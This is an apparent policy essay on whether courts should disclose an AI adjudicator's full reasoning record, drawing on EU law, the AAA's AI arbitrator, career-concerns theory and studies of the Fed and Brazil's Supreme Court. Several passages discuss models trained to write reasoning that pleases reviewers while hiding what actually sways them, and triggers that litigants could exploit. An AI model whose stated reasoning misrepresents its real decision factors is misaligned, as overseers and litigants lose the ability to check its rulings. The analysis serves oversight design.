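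They had forecasting in mind, and the standard is sensible for that purpose. A tax authority that uses an algorithm to choose which returns to audit can defend the algorithm by showing that it finds more unpaid tax than the old method did. But a court cannot justify its reading of "cut off" by showing that its system is usually right. The household wants to know why this charter does or doesn't forbid a trickle, and a description of the system would not answer that, because it would be the same for every litigant.

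A language model can write reasons for the individual case, which supply much of what a general description leaves out, but only if those reasons are honest. If the newborn was the deciding factor in most of the runs but the ruling discusses dictionaries, the household has received reasons specific to its case that misstate why it was decided that way. Coglianese and Lehr mostly describe what American law compels agencies to disclose, and a court could decide to disclose more, so they contradict Linna and Linna less directly than it may seem.

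### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The provider must design the system to log events automatically, and must write technical documentation on how it built and tested the system. Regulators can ask for both. Unless another law sets a different period, whoever uses the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is less time than many appeals take.

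These duties would not produce a full record of a case. The logs are meant to help people notice risks and malfunctions, and the Act does not list the reasoning text among their required contents. Article 86 gives only people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A separate rule requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A judgment that a judge has checked and signed would probably fall within this exception.

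The logging and documentation duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used by courts, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

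The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed requirements as those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it may already apply. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a litigant who invoked the right before December 2027 could expect an argument about whether any system yet qualifies as high-risk.

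EU data protection law has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them since 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to explain the assessment properly. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm had to do more than communicate an algorithm. It had to describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer could understand which of their data it had used, and how.

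The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) goes further than the press release. In paragraph 59, which Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* discusses, the Court held that neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of all the steps in the decision is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A company that supplies only such a description has therefore not met its duty, though the Court did not forbid supplying one as an extra. heise online's *ECJ* points out that the company does not necessarily have to disclose the algorithm at all.

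An operator who answered the household with 600,000 words of reasoning text would fail this test. The Court suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. For the household, a sentence saying how the count changed without the newborn might be enough.

The judgment concerned a credit agency, and its application to courts is uncertain. The right generally covers only decisions that a machine makes on its own, so it does not apply when a judge seriously reviews a draft ruling, but it may apply when a judge signs whatever the system produces. In 2023, the Court had treated a credit score itself as an automated decision where the lender relied on it heavily. A litigant could make the same argument about draft rulings if judges almost never changed them.

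### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs private arbitrations, in which parties agree to have an arbitrator, rather than a court, decide their dispute. In November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained the AI arbitrator on past AAA construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. A human arbitrator signs every award.

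The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to opt in. They consent to an AI system making "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. Each party uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and correct mistakes. The system then summarises the whole case, including each party's position and the key issues, and adds a timeline. The parties can comment on the case summary and timeline for the arbitrator's benefit. The system also chooses the arbitrator from the association's roster, although a party may object for bias or another disqualifying reason.

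After the parties have commented, the system prepares an analysis of each key issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback. It then drafts an award with brief reasons and citations to the record. The arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, signs the final version. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AAA's documents differ on how much of this the parties see. The questions and answers on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page say explicitly that the parties see the summaries but not the analyses of the key issues or the draft award. An earlier set of answers, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, also excludes the draft. But an outline elsewhere on the *AI Arbitrator* page describes the parties validating or editing a "structured case narrative and analysis", which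 seems to cover more than the summaries. The explicit answer is the better guide to practice. The binding rules guarantee less than either version, giving the parties only a chance to comment on the summaries of their own claims, evidence and legal authorities.

The parties therefore check the system's summary of what they submitted, but do not see how it applies the law. If the water dispute went through this process, the household could correct a summary that got the flow rate wrong. It would not learn whether the draft had reached the opposite result from the award, or whether the arbitrator had signed the draft unchanged. Withholding the draft resembles how courts treat law clerks' drafts, and a loser who saw a draft in its favour would very likely challenge the award. But it also hides the difference between the draft and the award, which is the only thing that would show how much of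 the decision was human.

A party can ask the American Arbitration Association (AAA) for copies of case documents, but the AAA decides which are privileged or confidential. Its rules also bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify, much as the Supreme Court protected the Secretary of Agriculture in *Morgan*. After the award, the arbitrator may correct only clerical and calculation errors. American courts can set awards aside on narrow grounds, which do not usually include an ordinary mistake of law. The National Law Review lists as open questions whether parties will demand more disclosure about the use of AI and whether courts will look harder at awards that AI helped to write.

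The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers another way to learn how the system behaves. Its Resolution Simulator, which it describes as powered by the AI arbitrator, lets lawyers try out a dispute before filing and see how a neutral arbitrator might analyse it. A construction firm with many disputes could run a lot of them through the simulator and notice what kinds of argument tend to succeed. The firm would learn nothing about the draft in its own case, but it could use the simulator to rehearse its pleadings.

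### Personal data, sealed evidence and trade secrets

A court can take the names out of a 4,000-word ruling in an afternoon, but doing so for 600,000 words of reasoning text would take far longer. Removing names may not be enough to conceal identities when the text repeatedly mentions a newborn, an overdue bill and a particular street. The text will also contain guesses. One run might include speculation that the father lied about his income, which the model then drops for lack of evidence. A judge would leave such a guess out of her ruling, but anyone who read the model's full record could repeat it.

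Sealed evidence is harder to protect with an AI adjudicator than with a human judge. When a human judge relies on a sealed document, the court can issue a redacted ruling and keep the complete version under seal. An AI adjudicator that has read the document may paraphrase it anywhere in its reasoning text, and differently in each of 20 runs, so whoever redacts the record has to look for the information as well as the document's wording. Publishing the weights could also expose confidential cases if the developer trained the model on them, because researchers have got language models to reproduce passages of their training data. AAA awards are generally confidential, so the AAA has a good reason to keep its model private.

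Trade secrets may belong to a party, such as a builder whose prices are in evidence, or to the company that made the system. Under EU law, a company cannot refuse an explanation merely by claiming trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a firm claiming that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A court could use this form of graduated access for the most sensitive parts of a full record.

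Unlike the Austrian customer, a court that uses an AI adjudicator can choose its supplier. It can make access to the prompts, the reasoning text and a working copy of the system a condition of the contract, and buy from another company if the first refuses.

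## Theory: what observation does to a judge and to a machine

A court that can demand the full record must still work out whether publishing it would change the rulings. Economists have a theory about how observation affects people who act partly to influence what others think of their ability, a motive they call "career concerns". An AI adjudicator has no career, but the theory helps show which arguments for secrecy depend on the adjudicator having one.

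### Effort

In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) models an employee whose ability employers learn only by watching her work. Each year's wage depends on what they expect her to produce. A good year raises her future pay, so she works harder than she otherwise would.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, restate his formula for how hard she works. She adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the sum, over every future year *s*, of

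β^s × h / (H + s × h)

Here β is the value she puts on next year relative to this one, h measures how precisely a year's output reveals her ability, and H measures how much observers already know about it. If h and H are equal, the fraction for next year is 1/2. If closer observation makes her output four times as revealing, the fraction rises to 4/5 and she works harder. If observers already know ten times as much as a year's output would reveal, the fraction is 1/11, and her effort can do little to change their opinion of her.

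This is the discipline effect, and it should be strongest for newcomers. For a judge, effort would mostly mean reading the file and the precedents before she meets her colleagues. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected mathematical errors in Holmström's paper, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

### Observing the decision and observing its consequences

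A judge who has studied a case thoroughly may still vote against her own conclusion. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that an expert can make a worse decision when observers will see it, even if they also learn the outcome.

His numerical example is abstract, but it fits an auditor looking for fraud. Half the companies she examines are fraudulent. An able auditor always recognises fraud, but in an honest company she can only guess. A weak auditor guesses in both cases. Half of auditors are able, and none of them knows which kind she is.

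If the auditors all report what they think they see and clients later learn the truth, a client will put the chance that an auditor is able at 2/3 if she correctly reported fraud, and at zero if she missed it. If the company was honest, her rating stays at 1/2 whatever she reported, because both types were guessing. An auditor who cares only about her reputation can't lose by reporting fraud, so she does it even when she has seen nothing wrong. When every auditor does this, they are right half the time.

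Now suppose clients learn only whether each report was correct, not what it said. A correct report raises the auditor's rating to 3/5 whether or not it alleged fraud, so she reports honestly and is right 5/8 of the time. An investor can judge a fund manager this way, from the returns without seeing the holdings, but a court can't hide its ruling from the parties.

Prat also finds that watching the decision is safer when observers are more likely to learn its consequences, because only the fear of visible failure deters experts from conforming. Fox and Van Weelden add in *Costly transparency* that learning the consequences can do harm too, if one kind of error is worse than another. An expert who wants to be seen to be right will lean towards the more likely answer, and a criminal court that did the same would convict anyone who was probably guilty.

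### A judge with an unconventional reading

Suppose the water case goes to a human judge, and lawyers conventionally read "cut off" as a complete stop. That reading is right with probability 0.7. Half of judges are able and always work out the right reading. The other half are weak, and their analysis is no better than a coin flip. Nobody, including the judges themselves, knows which judges are which. The numbers are invented, and many lawyers would deny that the charter has a single right reading. *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy, 2005) also assumes that there is a single right answer, and defends this as an approximation to what everyone would agree on if they had the same information.

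This judge concludes from her analysis that a trickle does count as cutting off. In 1,000 such cases, judges would reach this unconventional reading 400 times, 225 times correctly and 175 times by mistake. Her reading is right with probability 0.56, so she should vote for it. If every judge follows her own analysis, the court is right 75% of the time.

But only 150 of those 400 judges are able. An observer who sees only her vote and expects judges to vote honestly will put the probability that she is able at 0.375. Of the 600 judges who reach the conventional reading, 350 are able, so the observer would put that probability at 0.583 if she voted for the conventional reading. She can therefore get a higher rating by voting for a reading she thinks is wrong.

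If every judge does this, the court is right only 70% of the time, and nobody learns anything about the judges from their votes. This is the conformity effect, and it can sustain itself because once observers expect everyone to conform, they rate a conventional vote at 0.5 and would presumably still rate an unconventional one at 0.375.

A judge who also cares about the law may resist. An honest vote raises her chance of being right by 0.125 and lowers her rating by 0.208. She will vote honestly if she values a correct ruling at least 1.7 times as much as a rise in her rating from 0 to 1. Many judges may well do so, especially those with life tenure and no hope of promotion.

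Voting honestly also becomes the better choice again if the right reading later becomes known. A correct vote then gets a rating of 0.667, because able judges are right twice as often as weak ones, and a wrong vote gets 0. The judge with the unconventional reading has a 0.56 chance of the higher rating if she votes honestly and a 0.44 chance if she conforms.

| What observers learn | Expected rating if she votes honestly | Expected rating if she conforms |
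|---|---|---|
| Only her vote | 0.375 | 0.583 |
| Her vote, and later the right reading | 0.375 | 0.292 |

If the chance that the right reading becomes known is the same whichever way she votes, she does better to be honest when that chance is above about 71%. It is rarely close to that high in legal interpretation. When a bail judge releases a defendant, people can check her prediction by seeing whether the defendant turns up for trial. But as Levy points out, nobody may ever discover whether a judge interpreted the law correctly. An appeal gives a second opinion, but most losing parties don't appeal, and the judges who hear the appeal may have the same respect for convention.

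If judges know how able they are, as Levy assumes, the bias is toward unconventional votes instead. In the example, weak judges would decide best by ignoring their own analysis and voting for the conventional reading, and the court would be right 85% of the time. But if only able judges cast unconventional votes, casting one would make a judge look able, so weak judges would start to do it too. They would stop gaining from this once they did it 30% of the time, and the court would then be right only 79% of the time.

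Levy finds that judges who want a reputation contradict earlier decisions too often, although the fear of reversal restrains the weakest. She also finds that judges behave better when the people who promote them learn the truth only from appeals than when those people can check every case. With the same numbers, if the truth is always revealed, a weak judge expects a rating of 0.30 from an unconventional vote and 0.35 from a conventional one. If only unconventional rulings go to appeal, the judge's expected rating from a conventional vote rises to 0.41, which gives her more reason to follow precedent.

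Publicity therefore makes a court timid or showy depending on how well its judges know their own limits. Hansen and colleagues conclude from the theoretical literature that publicity strengthens whichever tendency is already there.

### Courts with several judges

Suppose two judges of the original kind, who don't know their own ability, hear the water case together and publish their separate views. An observer initially rates each judge at 0.5. If they disagree, the conventional judge's rating falls to 0.47 and the unconventional judge's to 0.20. If they agree, both ratings rise to 0.64 for the conventional reading or 0.53 for the unconventional one. Public disagreement therefore lowers the ratings of both judges, including the one who chose the conventional reading.

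Visser and Swank (2005) build a general model of this in *On Committees of Experts*. In the model, able members always see the same thing, so an open disagreement proves that at least one member is weak. Members therefore want to present a united front, even if they have argued in private.

Visser and Swank find another distortion when the public sees only the joint decision. If a committee sensibly adopts the unconventional option only when every member favours it, adopting it shows that the members agreed. In the two-judge example, a joint ruling for the unconventional reading gives each judge a reputation of 0.53, and a ruling for the conventional one gives 0.49. So hiding the votes, as the EU court does, wouldn't remove the reputational motive, though in this example it would make the motive much weaker and reverse its direction.

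In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) studies how secrecy interacts with the voting rule. If a committee votes in secret and needs a supermajority to approve a reform, members concerned with their reputations vote against reforms more often, which makes reforms even harder to pass. Publishing the votes removes this effect. But she finds that a secret procedure with the right voting rule may still produce better decisions than an open one.

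Laboratory evidence supports only part of the theory. Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, had half their subjects form two-member committees and the other half rate the members' ability. As the theory predicts, raters gave higher ratings to committees that took the risky, unconventional decision. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings distorted their decisions no more often than the others. Raters also learned considerably more about the members' ability when they could read statements about the members' confidence, which the theory predicts would be worthless. People may be less calculating than the models assume, although a laboratory session can't reproduce a judicial career.

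### Candor without a career

The Supreme Court also made the argument from candor in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Watergate tapes case, and Prat quotes that passage as an informal version of his own argument. An AI adjudicator has no promotion to win or colleagues to impress. If its weights are fixed and nothing in its input mentions publication, the operator can publish the reasoning text of a finished run without changing that run.

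Howard's worry that a judge finds it harder to drop a position once she has defended it in front of reporters also does not apply to a model. Its early sentences may well influence its later ones, but any such influence does not depend on whether someone reads them afterwards.

The discipline effect mostly disappears too. The operator decides how long the model reasons and how many times it runs, so nobody has to watch the model to make it read the file. If publication makes anyone more careful, it will be the people who choose the documents and write the instructions. For example, an operator may leave out the instruction "prefer the reading that keeps utilities solvent" if they know the household will read it.

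Publication could still change what a machine produces in later cases, most obviously through training. Developers train models on huge collections of text, which would include published records unless somebody kept them out. A later model might then learn an earlier one's mistakes along with its law. A developer might also train the model to write reasoning text that reviewers like. If the developer penalised every mention of the newborn in the water case, the model might stop giving weight to the newborn, or it might merely stop mentioning it. A reviewer could not tell which had happened without rerunning the case with the newborn removed.

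Observation can also shape AI adjudicators through the choice of successor models, even if nobody trains on the record. Suppose a court is choosing between two models. One follows its own analysis and, like the honest judges in the example, is right 75% of the time. The other always adopts the conventional reading and is right 70% of the time. If the court goes by how often each model's published reasoning satisfies conventional lawyers, the second model will score 100% and the first 60%, so the court will choose the less accurate one. Its choice has the same effect as ambition has on a human judge, even though neither model has any ambition.

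A court can guard against this by testing both models on disputes to which it already knows the answer, which is hardly possible with human judges. Honesty is rewarded in the example because the truth is later revealed, and these tests reveal it. They would have to be large, since a court would need about 1,250 test cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 75%. The court would also have to keep the answers secret, or developers could train their models on them.

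Third, a model's reasoning could become blander or more cautious if the operator mentions publication in the standing instructions, or if the model learned in training that courts publish such text. This could happen even if the model doesn't care about its reputation, because it was trained on a great deal of writing by people who cared about theirs. The operator can test the effect of an instruction by running the same file with and without it, but the effect of training is much harder to test.

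The argument from candor therefore doesn't justify withholding a fixed model's record if nobody trains or selects later models by how the record reads, and if the model behaves the same whether or not it expects readers. If either condition fails, a different version of the argument applies, because the developer may end up with a model whose reasoning text looks good but explains little about how it decides.

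*How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Visser, Swank and Swank, 2007) predicts that expert committees will meet privately before their public meetings if they have to publish transcripts. An operator could similarly try out a case on an unrecorded copy of the model, adjust the instructions until the result looked respectable, and only then start the official run. Requiring the operator to publish the official record would not prevent this unless the operator also had to log every other run on the same case.

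### Colleagues and panels of models

Collegiality has no obvious place in a court that uses one model. None of the 20 runs in the water case has access to another's output, so there is no persuasion between runs and no embarrassment in conceding.

A court could instead use a panel of several models that exchange drafts before they vote. If three models are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the developers train them on each other's published records until they all make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 75% of the time, the same as a single model.

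Although those models have no reputations, their suppliers do. If the court publishes every split, a supplier whose model is often outvoted will look bad, just as the unconventional judge does when her disagreement becomes public, and it can retrain the model to agree more. A panel of machines could therefore present the united front that Visser and Swank describe because of the companies that supply them. A supplier probably also knows more about its model's weaknesses than the court does, so one with a weak model might behave like Levy's weak judges and train it to produce the occasional striking dissent.

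The collegiality argument still applies to a panel of models if suppliers can see how the models split and adjust them in response. The court could reduce the problem by storing each model's answer before it receives the others' drafts, and letting a reviewer read those first answers in confidence. The reviewer would see which models changed their votes and what material they had received beforehand. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, note that when the truth never comes out, committee members judge each other by how they deliberate, while outsiders judge them by the group's decision. The confidential reviewer would have an insider's view without giving suppliers a reason to compete in public.

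### Independence and the human who signs

Although a government can't intimidate a model, it can replace one, and keeping the model's reasoning secret would do little to prevent that. Hiding the votes protects the EU's judges only because several of them share each ruling. If a single AI adjudicator makes the rulings, a ministry that keeps losing will know which model to replace without reading any of its reasoning.

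Secrecy might even make the problem worse. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* calls the threat to judicial independence the greatest long-term danger of advanced AI judges, and warns that such judges could help authoritarian governments. A government that controlled the adjudicator could most easily influence rulings through the standing instructions, and disclosing those instructions would expose the interference. A court could also adapt the human rights court's fixed, non-renewable terms by keeping each model version for a set period and having someone outside the government choose the next one.

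The independence argument is much stronger for a human judge who reviews the machine's draft, because she, unlike the machine, has a career. The worked example applies to her if "the draft" replaces "the conventional reading". The draft is right 70% of the time. When she thinks it is wrong, she should follow her own view, which is right with probability 0.56. But if the court publishes the draft beside her ruling, observers will rate her at 0.375 if she departs from it and at 0.583 if she signs it unchanged. Disclosure meant to show that a human remains in charge would therefore give her a reason to sign drafts she thinks are wrong.

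This argument holds only if observers trust the draft at least as much as they trust the judge, and nobody finds out later who was right. Where it holds, the American Arbitration Association has a better reason to withhold drafts than it might seem, because withholding them lets arbitrators rewrite them without anyone knowing. A court could still publish how often its judges as a group depart from drafts, which would tell the public roughly how much of the work was human without identifying the judge who disagreed.

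A promise that the drafts will stay secret may be hard to keep, though. Prat notes that an observer who has good reason to promise beforehand not to look will always gain from looking once the decision has been made. A judge whose edits sit on a server has to rely on such a promise, unlike judges who talk in a closed room and take no notes. A court that wants her to feel free to disagree may have to write the secrecy into law.

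### What readers would do with the record

Some arguments for secrecy don't depend on the judge's motives. Prat distinguishes his own argument from one of these, the "third-party rationale" that outsiders may use the information in ways that hurt the person it was meant for. An investor might like a fund to disclose its holdings every day, but rivals would then copy its strategy or trade ahead of it. To deal with this, US regulators had proposed more frequent disclosure with a delay, usually of sixty days. Because the harm comes from what readers do with the information, such arguments apply equally to a machine's record and a judge's.

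The argument from authority carries over to an AI adjudicator. If the six contrary runs were published, the utility could quote them much like dissents, even though nobody wrote them out of conviction. But the human rights court's reply carries over too. A household that lost by 14 to 6 might be glad to learn that its argument had been taken seriously, and anyone deciding whether to appeal would want to know that the case was close. Hiding the split to make the court look more certain than it is would be the "Platonic lie" that Howard rejected. Concern for the court's authority is, if anything, a reason to explain the split carefully and say that only the published ruling is binding, rather than to keep the split secret.

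Abandoned lines of reasoning cause more trouble. They could alarm people outside the case, as Justice Rutledge's remark about private schools would have done if he had made it in public. In one run, the model might consider whether the charter forbids the utility to raise its prices for households in arrears, and drop the idea two paragraphs later, but a newspaper could still report it. Lawyers would also search the record for passages they could use in argument. If only one passage in every 10,000 words were embarrassing out of context, the 600,000 words in the water case would contain 60 of them.

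If appeal courts accepted such passages as evidence that a ruling was wrong, operators would have a strong reason to train their models not to write anything that could be quoted against a ruling. A court could prevent this with a rule like the one that protects juries. Lawyers could not challenge a ruling merely because the model had considered a bad argument, but they could if the record gave clear signs that the model had relied on something forbidden, such as the household's ethnicity. The reviewer could then remove the forbidden fact and run the case again, whereas an inquiry into a jury's decision can go no further than what jurors remember. Under such a rule, the fact that the record contains discarded reasoning would no longer be a strong argument for withholding it from the parties, though it would still be a reason to keep it out of the newspapers.

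Litigants could also tailor their filings to past records, and a court should want some of this. Lawyers have always studied published opinions to learn which arguments succeed, and a household that learns to report its exact flow rate will file a better complaint. Tailoring becomes a problem when it exploits details that sway the model but have no legal relevance. After reading a few hundred records, a law firm might notice that the model favours households whose complaints contain the word "newborn", and every complaint would then mention a baby. The utility would probably find such triggers first, because it would have more cases and more money than any household.

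Publishing the record also lets critics find the triggers, and a developer can correct a model more easily than anyone can correct a judge. The benefit depends on whether critics find the triggers before people who would exploit them. A court could give the full record to its reviewer immediately and to the public only after retiring that version of the model, when the known triggers would be less useful. Some might still work on the next version, which may come from the same company and have been trained on much of the same text. The reviewer would therefore have to test the old triggers on the new model before the court used it.

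## Natural experiments: committees and courts whose deliberations were opened

Publicity can make committee members prepare better, conform or show off, and theory alone can't predict which. Two institutions changed their rules suddenly enough for researchers to compare behaviour before and after. The US Federal Reserve began publishing transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay, and Brazil's Supreme Court put its deliberations on live television. Fed committee members then debated less, while the Brazilian justices debated more.

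### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks all join its discussions, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that only the minutes survived, but before recording over the tapes, staff typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and kept a copy.

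In 1993, Congressman Henry Gonzalez pressed the Fed to be more open. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned the House Banking Committee against publishing what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said in their meetings. He explained that members tested many ideas, rejected a lot of them, and often changed their views as they listened. He said they could not do this if they worried that their half-formed ideas would soon become public, and he feared that the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Judges make the same argument from candor when they defend secret deliberation.

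Most members learned that the transcripts existed during a conference call on 15 October 1993. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old ones with a five-year lag. It did not formally extend the policy to new meetings until February 1995, but members expected it to, and from November 1993 they spoke on the assumption that the public would eventually read the transcripts.

This is unusually good material for a study because the members did not choose the change, and dissatisfaction with their debates did not cause it. Researchers can also read what members said when they thought nobody would ever know. Howard had no such record when he argued that US Supreme Court justices change their minds more easily in private.

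Ellen Meade and David Stasavage were the first to use it. Meade had read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed or wanted a higher or lower one. She looked at the discussion because the formal votes were nearly always close to unanimous. According to Lopes (2018), in *Television and Judicial Behavior*, Meade and Stasavage found that members voiced fewer disagreements after the change and were less likely to change their position between the discussion and the vote. The formal votes showed no effect. These findings fit Greenspan's warning, but they come from a simple comparison of two periods, and members may have had less to disagree about in the later one because of economic conditions.

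### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues used software to measure the same transcripts in more detail. Each meeting had two main discussions. In the economic discussion, members described the state of the economy, mostly from material they had spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, Greenspan said what he wanted to do and the others responded, so they had to improvise more.

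Hansen and colleagues counted the words, statements, questions and numbers in what each member said at each meeting. They also used a statistical method that sorts words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, such as inflation or trade. They then measured how many topics each member covered and how closely her choice of topics matched the committee's average. They used Meade's data to estimate, from the topics a member talked about, how likely she was to disagree with Greenspan. The comparison covers four years on each side of November 1993 and includes only the 19 people who were members at the time, so that later appointments don't affect the averages.

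After the change, members spoke about 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They gave longer speeches and interrupted each other less.

These averages have other possible explanations. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and deleting short interjections would make members appear to speak less often. Also in 1993, the economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates that may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

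### New members and experienced members

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer and more experienced members who sat in the same meetings. Changes in the economy or in economic theory should affect everyone, but if publicity was the cause, newer members should have changed more because their reputations were less settled.

They did. The right-hand column below shows how much more a member's behaviour changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before the change.

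| Measure | Average change | Extra change for the newer member |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |

In the economic discussion, newer members also spent more time on data and raised more topics that their colleagues were not talking about. Hansen and colleagues see this as the discipline effect, since a member who has prepared more has more to report. The conformity effect appeared in the policy discussion, where newer members kept to a narrower range of topics and the estimated probability that they would not disagree with Greenspan rose by 3.5% relative to experienced members.

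The evidence that newer members withdrew from the policy debate is stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreements. The 3.5% figure is small, and it stopped being statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues sorted the words into 70 topics. They also made the comparison using Meade's record of who disagreed and found no significant difference between new and experienced members.

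The evidence for discipline is also weak in one place. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990, when nothing relevant had changed. Almost every effect disappeared, as it should have. But newer members' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion came out at 47.5%, almost exactly the same as the estimate for the actual date. The 47.5% estimate is too imprecise to count as an effect, but newer members may already have been citing more figures before anyone knew about the transcripts. The other signs of discipline, such as the wider range of topics, did not appear in the check. Even so, citing more figures doesn't show that a member has studied them, since she may only want to look as though she has.

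### Which effect was stronger

To weigh discipline against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method like the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member counts as influential if influential colleagues later take up the topics she discussed. After the change, newer members gained influence relative to experienced ones, by 2% to 7% within a meeting and 1% to 6% from one meeting to the next, depending on how the similarity of topics is measured. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%. Hansen and colleagues conclude that newer members spoke up less often but said more of substance when they did, and that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

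Conformity could produce part of this result. Topics carry over from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who talks about what everyone else is talking about will seem to have predicted the next discussion. This is less of a problem for the gain within meetings, which is measured from the economic discussion, where newer members had become less like their colleagues, so that gain is the better evidence that discipline mattered. Neither figure measures whether the committee set interest rates better, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that it did.

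Two political scientists, Woolley and Gardner, measured how often members gave reasons, which is closer to what a reviewer of court rulings would care about. They counted words that signal reasoning, such as those that introduce a premise or a conclusion. After controlling for other factors, they found that publication had no separate effect on how often members used these words. Who chaired the committee mattered much more, and members used them more when they disagreed more often and shared the speaking time more equally. This is compatible with the other findings. Members seem to have questioned each other less but kept giving reasons, which they can do as easily in a prepared speech as in an argument.

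### Conversations outside the meeting

The transcripts leave out anything members said to each other outside the meetings. Visser and colleagues' theory predicts that committees will meet privately before a public meeting, and they argue that this happened at the Fed after 1993. Lopes describes their evidence as Meade and Stasavage's data supplemented with anecdotes.

Some private discussion took place. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, wrote that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. But Meyer joined the Board in 1996, so his account can't show whether Greenspan did this before the transcripts came to light.

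Hansen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that private meetings explain their results. US open-government law forbids federal bodies to hold a private meeting of all their members beforehand, and the committee largely follows this law although it isn't bound by it. The results also became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents and left out the governors, who worked in the same buildings as Greenspan. This suggests that Greenspan's visits did not produce the pattern. But the test cannot show whether such visits became more common, and nobody kept transcripts of the conversations.

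### Brazil's Supreme Court on television

Brazil's Supreme Court already let anyone attend its sessions in person when TV Justiça, a public television channel, began broadcasting them live in August 2002. The Brazilian evidence is therefore about adding a much larger audience, and cannot show what happens when a court that has deliberated in secret starts deliberating in public.

At a session, the rapporteur, the justice in charge of the case, reads out an opinion. The others vote in turn, either reading out their own opinions or simply agreeing. The justices often interrupt each other. The court publishes the individual opinions with a transcript of the discussion rather than combining them into a joint opinion. Marco Aurélio Mello, the court's president in 2002, introduced the broadcasts without a vote. A colleague who asked why recalled Mello saying that he knew he would lose. So most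 of the justices, like the members of the Fed's committee, had not chosen the change.

Lopes collected all 1,678 final decisions that the full court made from 1988 to 2015 in direct challenges to laws. He assumed that justices respond to the number of people they expect to be watching, and that more people watch cases about federal laws than cases about one state's law. He then compared how the two kinds of case changed. The averages below are in pages.

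| | Before television | After television |
|---|---|---|
| One justice's opinion, federal law | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| One justice's opinion, state law | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Discussion in a case, federal law | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| Discussion in a case, state law | 0.3 | 2.5 |

If the state cases show what would have happened anyway, television added 3.9 pages to each opinion in a federal case and 8.8 pages to the discussion. When Lopes controlled for the year, the justice, the outcome and other features of the case, the effects shrank to 2.2 and 5.3 pages. When he also dropped the first five and last five years, they fell to 1.5 and 3.0 pages, but both were still statistically significant.

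The timing makes it less certain that the broadcasts led to longer opinions. Lopes found no significant increase in length until he included data up to the end of 2005, more than three years after the broadcasts began. He suggests that hardly anyone could watch at first, because only a couple of cable companies carried the channel. That is plausible, but new justices also joined in those years, and a constitutional reform in 2004 gave the court more power over the lower courts and over which appeals it heard. Discussions in federal cases had already started to grow in the late 1990s, before there were any cameras.

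The comparison with state cases isn't perfect either, because the court televised those too. Lopes has underestimated television's effect if it caused the longer discussions in state cases, but overestimated it if, as he suspects, justices took time away from state cases to perform in federal ones.

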